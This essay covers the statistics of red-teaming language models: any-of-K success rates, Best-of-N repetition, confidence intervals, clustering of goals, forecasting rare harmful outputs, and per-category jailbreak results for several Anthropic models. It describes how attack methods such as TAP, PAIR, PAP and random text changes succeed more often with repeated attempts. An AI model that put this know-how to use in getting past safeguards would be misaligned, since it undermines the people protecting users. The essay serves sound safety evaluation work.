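Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench goals. For each goal, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average across goals shrank much more slowly. Once the attacker had achieved most goals, the share still unachieved after *K* attempts was roughly *a* × *K*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* depend on the model. This happens when a small number of goals have extremely low success probabilities, because those goals determine the rate after the easier ones have succeeded. The attacker achieved every goal against Llama 3 8B within its budget, so that model had no such group of very hard goals and did not follow this pattern.

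Which attack looks stronger can also depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small random text changes used in Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per goal, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75%.

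Results for different values of *K* can sometimes be put on the same footing. If testers made *n* independent attempts at a goal and saw *c* successes, the estimated chance of at least one success in a smaller number *K* is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* attempts from *n*. The three vulnerable privacy goals had five, three and two successes in five attempts. Their any-of-2 estimates are 100%, 90% and 70%, and the other seven goals have estimates of zero. The any-of-2 rate for privacy is therefore 26%, between the 20% for one attempt and the 30% for five. This works only if the attacker didn't stop early and the log includes the failures.

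Predicting the result of more attempts than the tester made is harder. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of achieving a goal, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. A tester who saw no successes would estimate the probability as zero and predict that 1,000 attempts would also fail, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is over 99%. Feng and colleagues tested this method, which applies the formula to each goal's observed success rate. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were wrong by 12 percentage points on average.

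They reduced the average error to 1.7 points by fitting one curve, a Beta distribution, to the success probabilities of all the goals together. The curve allows for goals that are vulnerable but haven't succeeded yet. Its shape supplies the exponent *b* in the prediction

share unachieved after *N* attempts = share unachieved after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*b*

If 40% of goals remain after 100 attempts and *b* is 0.4, about 16% should remain after 1,000. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals, so testers would have to refit it if they changed any of them.

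### The success rate of a single attack

The probability *p* for a goal is an average over the prompts an attacker might write. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured success separately for each prompt. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one unchanged 50 times against an application that also used GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often.

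The average of these 384 rates estimates the same quantity as running every attack once, but the individual rates contain more information. For example, two attackers could both succeed 10% of the time. Each of attacker A's prompts works one time in ten. One in ten of attacker B's prompts always works, and the rest never do. If testers pick one prompt at random and run it 20 times, they have an 88% chance of at least one success with attacker A and a 10% chance with attacker B. If they use 20 new prompts instead, the chance is 88% for both. An any-of-20 rate is therefore ambiguous unless the testers state whether they repeated one prompt or used 20 different ones.

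Attacker B's successful prompts are also more dangerous once somebody finds them, because they work every time. Developers can reproduce them easily too, which makes the weakness easier to fix.

Freenor and colleagues used the success rates of individual attacks to improve their attacker. They found pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, then asked a model to use the contrast to write better instructions for the attacker. This raised the average success rate more than the same procedure did with one run per attack. A single run is a noisy label because an attack that works 30% of the time will look like a failure 70% of the time. The experiment used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, so the gain may not carry over to other models. Repeating the attacks also took 19,200 queries, which could have been used to try many more attacks.

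### Comparing rates from different studies

An *estimand* is the true quantity that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. It depends on the *threat model*, which consists of the success criterion, goals and attack conditions, and on the rule for combining attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if their estimands are comparable and each rate validly measures its own estimand. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

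A 2023 paper on jailbreaking Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival called GCG, but it measured the two rates differently. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG spent 500 steps refining a string of text to add to the prompt, but the target then produced only one response to the final version.

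The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of goals for which at least one of 392 tries succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single try. If each try at a goal had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time. We therefore can't tell from these two numbers which method is better. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using different strings from its 500 steps.

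Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, sampling 49 responses per goal at each setting. On Llama 2 13B, the single-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many goals and slightly more likely on goals where it had been almost impossible. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average, but over 49 tries the small gains on hard goals had a much larger effect on the chance of at least one success.

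A larger evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods tried each method about 50 times per goal but tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded on 83% of goals. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model, so it would be hard to argue that they beat simple repetition. Any-of-*K* rates for new attacks should be reported with this baseline at the same *K*.

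Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack template works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If three templates each work on 30% of goals, with no overlap, the first calculation gives 90% and the second gives 30%.

Comparing models' success rates is reasonable within one run if every model faces the same goals, attacker and number of attempts, and if the judge's error rates are similar for all of them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a red-teaming framework, treats success rates as comparable across models in general, but rates from different runs may not be.

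### How the mix of goals can reverse a ranking

Suppose two teams each test a target with 100 goals and make one attempt per goal. Their goals come from the same two categories but in different proportions.

| | Cybersecurity | Fraud | Pooled | Category-averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target A | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 21% | 15% |
| Target B | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16% | 25% |

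Target A is safer in both categories, but its pooled rate is worse because most of its goals came from fraud, where both targets are weak. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) calls this a Simpson's reversal, in which one model is better in every case and worse overall. To remove it, the teams can weight both targets' category rates by the same mix of goals. A then has the lower overall rate whatever the mix. With 80% fraud goals, A's rate would be 21% and B's 34%. With 20% fraud goals, the rates would be 9% and 16%.

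The mix of categories can differ even when two teams start with the same list of goals. Server errors may remove more attempts from one category than another, and an attacker that stops at its first success makes fewer attempts in the easier categories. The hypothetical run avoids this because it has five attempts at every goal.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) made a similar adjustment to compare attack techniques in a game where players try to get past a chatbot's defences. Players used the techniques in different proportions against different models and levels of the game, so a technique's raw success rate partly reflected the defences it was used against. The study estimated how often each technique would succeed if all of them were used against the same mix of models and levels. There was too little data on one technique, input obfuscation, to adjust for the model as well as the level.

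Rankings can be steadier than this example suggests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that models with good overall results generally did well against each of five groups of attacks. The failure rates varied much more. Attacks that combine several tools caused the most failures on every model, with rates of 28% for GPT-4o and 66% for Mistral Large 3. When all models face the same cases, a model that is safer in every group must also be safer overall. A single overall rate may then be enough to rank the models, but a developer would still need the group rates to see which kinds of attack a model fails against.

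### What the goals in a category ask for

The evaluation of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten in each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, such as adult content, the plain requests succeeded as often as 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that no provider would reasonably forbid. One adult-content prompt, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. An answer to it counts as a successful attack even if the answer breaks no policy.

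Their detailed audit covers the ten prompts on political activities, which they compared with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Several prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, and a model can say yes without writing any. In the example responses, Llama 3 refused the one prompt judged a clear violation.

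The original evaluation reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated these as evidence that the models failed to enforce OpenAI's ban. But if an attack succeeds on eight of these ten prompts, at most one of those successes can be a clear violation. A more accurate judge of compliance would not fix this, because the problem is in the goals the prompts set. The detailed audit covers only one category, so it doesn't establish how many of the other 150 prompts have the same problem.

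Even when every goal is in the right category, some categories can be harder than others. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. In the hypothetical run, the attempt rate is 20% for privacy and 2% for cybersecurity. The defender may be worse at protecting privacy, or the ten privacy goals may have been easier. Comparing two defenders on the same ten goals avoids this problem. Comparing categories makes sense if the goals in each are a sample of harmful requests from real users, because the rates then describe how often the defender fails in practice.

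### What a category table has to state

Testers need to report each percentage with the two counts used to calculate it and the unit counted. For an any-of-*K* rate, they also need to give *K* and say whether the attempts were repeats or new prompts and whether the attacker stopped at its first success.

The denominator of a success rate may include only some of the cases. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports one attack success rate over all cases and another over the cases where the agent completed the user's task. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30 of 100 cases. The agent completes the user's task in 40 of the 100, and the attack succeeds in 16 of those 40. The success rate is 30% over all cases and 40% over the completed ones. The second rate may be more relevant to hidden attacks, since a user whose task is finished has less reason to suspect anything.

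A percentage beside a category may be its share of all successful attacks rather than its success rate. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, reports each type of harm as a share of the scenarios that its judges confirmed as harmful. In the hypothetical run, this method would give cybersecurity 33%, because it accounts for 15 of the 45 successes, even though only 2% of cybersecurity attempts succeeded. The category percentages in *X-AgentRed* need not add up to 100%, because a scenario can belong to several categories and the denominator includes 11 scenarios in which the judges agreed that there was harm but not on its type.

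Refusals by the target and blocks by a guard are failed attacks and belong in the denominator. Server errors and account suspensions need their own count in each category, so that readers can calculate the rate with and without them. If 20 of the 200 fraud attempts had ended in server errors and 20 others had succeeded, the success rate would be 10% with the errors included and 11.1% without them. The attacker's refusals belong in the denominator when measuring how capable the attacker is, but not when measuring how well the defender resists.

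The table should also state the judge's criterion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 report an attack success rate, but 23 of the 76 do not define harmfulness. The success rate also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. On Claude Opus 4.8, *X-AgentRed* had a success rate of 7.6% when both judges had to agree that an attack succeeded and 28.4% when either judge's verdict was enough.

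An overall rate needs its weights as well. For the goal column of the hypothetical run, the following note would be enough, along with a description of the judge:

Each success rate is the share of goals with at least one success in five attempts. The attacker made all five attempts at every goal, using a new prompt each time. There were 10 privacy goals, 40 fraud goals and 150 cybersecurity goals. The overall rate of 13.5% weights every goal equally. Refusals and blocks count as failures. There were no server errors, and the attacker never refused.

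## What a small number of trials can show

Privacy and fraud both have a 30% rate in the goal column, but the privacy figure comes from 3 of 10 goals and the fraud figure from 12 of 40. With ten other privacy goals, the attacker might easily have succeeded on one or on five. A confidence interval measures how much a rate could plausibly vary by chance.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose testers draw *n* goals independently and at random from a large population, and the attacker would achieve a share *θ* of that population in five attempts each. The number of goals it achieves in the test, *S*, then follows the binomial distribution:

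P(*S* = *s*) = C(*n*, *s*) × *θ*^*s* × (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *s*)

If *θ* is 30%, a test with ten goals gives exactly three successes only 27% of the time, and one or none 15% of the time.

The textbook interval replaces this distribution with a normal curve. It uses the observed rate *p* and its standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

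This interval is unreliable when the observed success rate is near zero. For 1 success in 10 trials, it runs from −9% to 29%, though a success rate can't be negative. For 0 in 10, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove no attack can work.

The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The *Wilson interval* instead contains every value of *θ* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *θ* itself. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

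[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the value of *θ* at which a result at or below the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the value at which a result at or above the observed one has a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

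A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about *θ* before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, the updated distribution after *s* successes in *n* trials is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*). The 95% interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. Someone who accepts the prior can say that *θ* has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, a claim that a confidence interval from a single study does not support.

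For the hypothetical run, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| | Goals achieved | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Privacy | 3 of 10 | 1.6–58.4% | 10.8–60.3% | 6.7–65.2% | 10.9–61.0% |
| Fraud | 12 of 40 | 15.8–44.2% | 18.1–45.4% | 16.6–46.5% | 18.1–45.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 12 of 150 | 3.7–12.3% | 4.6–13.5% | 4.2–13.6% | 4.7–13.5% |

The number of goals matters much more than the choice of method. With any of these methods, ten privacy goals are too few to distinguish a defender that seldom leaks from one that leaks on most goals. Even with 150 cybersecurity goals, the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end.

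### The debate over error bars

Developers have often published evaluation scores without confidence intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, Miller (2024) urged them to report a standard error with every score and recommended the normal approximation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation when a score averages many independent results.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agreed with reporting error bars but objected to calculating them with the normal approximation. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the score varies, also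 fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%.

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal-approximation intervals.

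An average over all possible rates also understates the problem for red-teaming, where rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 goals produces no successes 37% of the time, and the normal interval then misses the true rate. The normal interval contains the true rate in only 63% of tests, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that it shouldn't be treated as usually good enough, because one can't easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. There is little reason to reject that argument for a category with 10 or 40 goals. Miller's advice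 on related questions and on comparing models still matters whichever interval testers choose.

### When no attack succeeds

After *n* failures and no successes, the useful figure is an upper bound. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of *θ* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *θ*)^*n* = 0.05, so *θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attacker succeeds on none of *n* goals, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/*n*, unless *n* is very small. The bound is 26% for 0 of 10 and 1% for 0 of 300. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 goals without a success.

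Bootstrap intervals can understate this uncertainty when every attempt fails, because resampling a list of failures only produces more failures. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, the bootstrap interval for a result with no successes ran from 0% to 0%. The paper also reports the exact upper bound of 3.6%.

The bound applies to the rate of successes the judge counts. If the judge catches only three-quarters of real successes and raises no false alarms, counting 0 successes in 300 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3%.

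The bound also requires 300 separate goals. If testers made 30 attempts at each of ten goals and all 300 failed, they would have good evidence about those ten goals. But the share of similar goals that an attacker could achieve in 30 attempts might still be as high as 26%, because the testers tried only ten.

### Repeated attempts at the same goal

In the privacy category, 10 of 50 attempts succeeded. If these were 50 independent trials, the rate of 20% would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. But all ten successes fell on three goals, which suggests that the trials were not independent, since a success on the first attempt at a goal is good reason to expect another at the same goal.

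Treating each goal as one observation is safer. The success rates of the ten goals are 100%, 60%, 40% and seven zeros. Their standard deviation is 35 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 11.2 points. The 50 attempts therefore estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 13 independent attempts would.

Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two variances the *design effect*. With *m* attempts at each goal and a correlation *ρ* between attempts at the same goal,

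design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here the ratio is 3.9, so *ρ* is about 0.7. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which apply the same idea to groups of any size. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

More attempts at the same goals help very little once the goals differ a lot. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. For *K* attempts at each of the ten privacy goals, the estimated variance is

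(0.112 + 0.06/*K*) / 10

The first number is the variance between goals, which more attempts per goal would not reduce. Even unlimited attempts would lower the standard error only from 11.2 points to 10.6. Adding ten goals with five attempts each would lower it to about 7.9.

This assumes that the ten goals represent a wider population. If the chatbot instead holds exactly ten secrets and the operators care about no others, differences between goals no longer add sampling error. Only the randomness of the attempts does, so the standard error is √(0.06/50), or 3.5 points, and the naive figure of 5.7 points is wrong whether the ten goals represent a wider population or are the full set.

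Some testers set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. Miller advises against this because it changes the model and can turn randomness within questions into differences between them. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

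### Goals from the same source

Goals can also resemble each other. A tester who needs 100 fraud goals may write ten and have a model produce ten variations of each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects the spread of scores, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

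The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases. With ten templates, they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still below 95% because ten templates give limited information about how much templates differ.

Qiu estimates *ρ* from other data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single attempts. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (equivalent to an any-of-16 rate), where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

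The extra data may already exist in logs from earlier targets. In Qiu's test on a programming benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects, results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the spread of scores for a typical one of the other 119 to within 3%, except when all the tasks came from one project. Red teams could try the same method, but Qiu tested it on mathematics and programming, not on attacks.

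Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are only a few groups. For the privacy attempts, the normal interval with the clustered standard error runs from −2% to 42%, so it again includes negative rates, which are impossible. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. For a small category, the simplest solution is probably to report the any-of-*K* rate with a Wilson interval, because each goal then counts once.

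### Comparing two rates

Privacy and fraud have identical any-of-5 rates, but that is weak evidence that the defender resists attacks in both categories equally well. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a true privacy rate 25 points below the fraud rate to one 33 points above it.

Testers can work out beforehand how many goals a comparison needs. They choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. They also choose the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and two separate groups of goals, the number needed in each group is about

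*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 10% attack success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 independent goals per group, and telling 5% from 10% takes about 435. So a defender that halves a low rate is harder to recognise than one that halves a high rate. No category in the hypothetical run has enough goals for either comparison.

Testing both defenders on the same goals can considerably reduce the number of goals needed. Suppose two defenders face the same 100 goals. The first leaks on 20, and the second leaks on 10, including eight of those 20. The difference is 10 points, give or take 9.8 if testers ignore the overlap, or 7.1 if they compare the defenders goal by goal. The margin is smaller in the second case because a goal's difficulty affects both defenders alike. With this much overlap, about 100 goals would be enough for 80% power, instead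 of 200 per group.

Only the goals on which the defenders differ help show which is better. In this example, the first defender alone leaks on 12 goals and the second alone on two. If the defenders were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. This test works for small counts because it doesn't use the normal approximation.

Miller strongly recommends paired comparisons. In his example, he calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power, and he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. However, he uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' scores, while his assumptions (both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. The correct answer is about 727 questions, still far more than most red-teaming categories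 contain.

### Many categories at once

Suppose testers compare two equally robust defenders in ten categories, with an independent test at the 5% level in each. The chance that at least one test is statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the report highlights only the category with the significant result, the difference will look like solid evidence of a weakness.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten categories, each test uses a level of 0.5%, and the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. The stricter level requires a larger sample. Telling 10% from 20% with the same power takes about 330 goals per group in every category.

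Ranking categories causes a related problem even without a statistical test. If ten categories of ten goals each (the category size in the evaluation of 17 jailbreaks) all have a true attack success rate of 20%, the worst category will show a rate of about 41% on average and the best about 3%. A developer who works on the worst category and then tests it on ten new goals should expect a rate of about 20%, even if the work achieved nothing.

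*Partial pooling* corrects for this by moving each category's rate towards the overall average, with small categories moving furthest. Suppose the true category rates average 20% and follow a Beta(4, 16) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 9 points. After *s* successes on *n* goals, the estimate for a category is

(4 + *s*) / (20 + *n*)

This is the same as adding 20 imaginary goals, four of them successes, to each category. A category with 5 successes in 10 goals gets an estimate of 9/30, or 30%. One with 50 in 100 gets 54/120, or 45%. Both had an observed rate of 50%, but the larger category's estimate moves less because it has more data. Feng and colleagues use the same updating rule for individual goals in their work on repeated sampling.

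In practice, testers have to estimate the Beta distribution from the categories themselves, and three categories are too few for that. Pooling can also hide a weakness. If a category's true rate is 60% and it has only ten goals, six successes would produce a pooled estimate of 33%. For categories where a single leak does serious damage, testers should therefore report the raw count and its interval beside the pooled estimate.

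### Forecasting rare successes

A deployed system may face far more attempts than any test includes. The Beta curve that Feng and colleagues used to predict success rates can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to achieve 95% of the goals. In three examples, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. With 40 goals instead of 159, the average error of the success-rate forecasts rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

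Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared methods of forecasting success rates on problems, including harmful requests, that had each been attempted 10,000 times. The most common method plots the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. It did particularly badly and often predicted rates above 100%. One reason is that all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. Another is that the curve may not yet have reached its final slope. A Beta distribution fitted directly to the counts of successes and failures did better.

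They also changed how testers divide attempts among goals. Each new attempt goes to the goal with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the goal with the fewest attempts. This makes sense for forecasting, because the hardest goals determine the success rate at large numbers of attempts. But the easy goals get very few attempts, so the raw attempt success rate from such a run would be far too low.

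These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If 100 attempts at a goal have all failed, its success probability per attempt might be zero or 1 in 10,000. The data can hardly distinguish the two, because even at 1 in 10,000, all 100 attempts would fail 99% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is zero in the first case and 63% in the second. The forecast for such a goal therefore comes from the other goals and the choice of a Beta distribution. In the data of *Depth, Not Breadth*, attempts at some goals succeeded almost every time and attempts at many others rarely or never did, and a single Beta distribution could not represent them.

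The method of Kazdan and colleagues also assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. It therefore doesn't apply to attackers such as PAIR, which use each failed attempt to adjust the next one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the effect of many different queries rather than many attempts at one goal. For each query, they estimated the probability *q* that the model would produce a harmful output, which can be well above zero even if no sampled output was harmful. They then converted *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

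For misuse, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, forecasts of the most dangerous query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

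Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They did not test what happens when attackers change their methods, as real attackers do.

### Making rare failures more common

Other methods deliberately make rare failures more frequent, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the target's internal activations to make it less safe, sample its responses to a prompt, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful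 response about 95% of the time. But the method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of extreme responses using only the target's responses. The method generates random prompts, keeps those whose responses are most extreme, and searches near them for more extreme ones. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of those pass the third, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The method took as few as 200 evaluations, but the researchers tested it on very long and repetitive responses, not on leakage.

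Eshra and colleagues define their probabilities relative to an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading these as rates in actual use. They also point out that ordinary automated red-teaming gives no probability for any specified distribution of prompts, because it concentrates on prompts that work.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tests unreleased models on real, anonymised conversations, and correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method estimated rates better than deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of prohibited content. These six included all four categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least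 1.5, but only two of the other five.

AlgeriaTech News reports that the forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by about a factor of ten, and that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a rate is below that level would take about 600,000 messages without a failure. The forecasts also describe ordinary conversations, so a low predicted rate is weak evidence of how the model would withstand a determined attacker.

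### Errors that no interval includes

These intervals all measure the effect of chance in drawing goals and attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

In the earlier example, the judge's measured rate was about 2.9% for a defender whose true rate was 1%. With 10,000 independent attempts, the interval would run from 2.6% to 3.2%. More attempts would narrow it around 2.9% without bringing it closer to the true rate.

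The error can be much larger than that. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent harmful requests repeatedly without changing them. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. An interval based on the first check could not have shown how much the result would change under the other two.

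The binomial model assumes that goals are drawn at random from a population, but people usually write them by hand or pick them because they look interesting. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a hypothetical, unseen population. For handpicked goals, the interval describes other goals that the same people might have written in the same way, not the requests that real attackers make. Testers can avoid this by drawing goals at random from a defined list, such as logged harmful requests, and reporting how they did it.

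A weak attacker can make a result even more misleading than a small sample can. In 2023, TAP achieved 2 of 50 goals (4%) against Llama-2-7B, with a Wilson interval from 1% to 13%. AgenticRed later achieved 96% against the same model on a different set of goals. Testing TAP on 5,000 goals would have made its interval much narrower, but 96% would still have been far outside it.

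## Independent campaigns that compare models by category

A comparison of models is easiest to interpret when they all face the same attacker. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses the same attacker for two of its three models. It also reports the number of successes for each model, attack method and category, so readers can check its conclusions.

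### Three Anthropic models and 7,826 goals

Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and an update called Fable 5.1. The 7,826 goals fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories of 28 to 599 goals each. Open models without safety training wrote the attacks.

The study used four kinds of attack. TAP searched a tree of prompts for up to three rounds, and PAIR refined its prompts for up to 12 rounds. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites a request once using a persuasion strategy, without feedback from the target. h4rm3l applies fixed transformations such as encodings, ciphers and role-play templates.

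The fixed transformations hardly ever worked. In 46,956 attempts on each model, the panel confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with neither h4rm3l nor PAIR, abandoning the latter because of its cost. Against Fable 5, a software fault stopped PAIR after 27 of the 55 subcategories. Franco calls the resulting 177 successes and 4.7% success rate lower bounds. The count is a lower bound, but the remaining subcategories could have raised or lowered the rate.

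The main comparison therefore uses only TAP and PAP, which were each run once per goal on all three models. Over 15,652 attempts per model, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Pooling all four methods would have lowered Opus 4.8's rate to about 2%, because the fixed transformations made up about 70% of the attempts on it.

Adding the TAP and PAP successes in Franco's table gives these totals:

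| Category | Goals (approx.) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethical and social | 990 | 108 (5.5%) | 87 (4.4%) | 249 (12.6%) |
| Privacy and data | 500 | 30 (3.0%) | 6 (0.6%) | 11 (1.1%) |
| Physical safety | 880 | 73 (4.2%) | 37 (2.1%) | 142 (8.1%) |
| Criminal and economic | 1,020 | 167 (8.2%) | 35 (1.7%) | 275 (13.5%) |
| Cybersecurity | 730 | 134 (9.2%) | 4 (0.3%) | 17 (1.2%) |
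| Information and politics | 530 | 37 (3.5%) | 41 (3.8%) | 77 (7.2%) |
| Content and culture | 540 | 59 (5.5%) | 32 (3.0%) | 102 (9.5%) |
| Intellectual property | 300 | 13 (2.1%) | 3 (0.5%) | 31 (5.1%) |
| Advice and manipulation | 1,590 | 120 (3.8%) | 104 (3.3%) | 303 (9.5%) |
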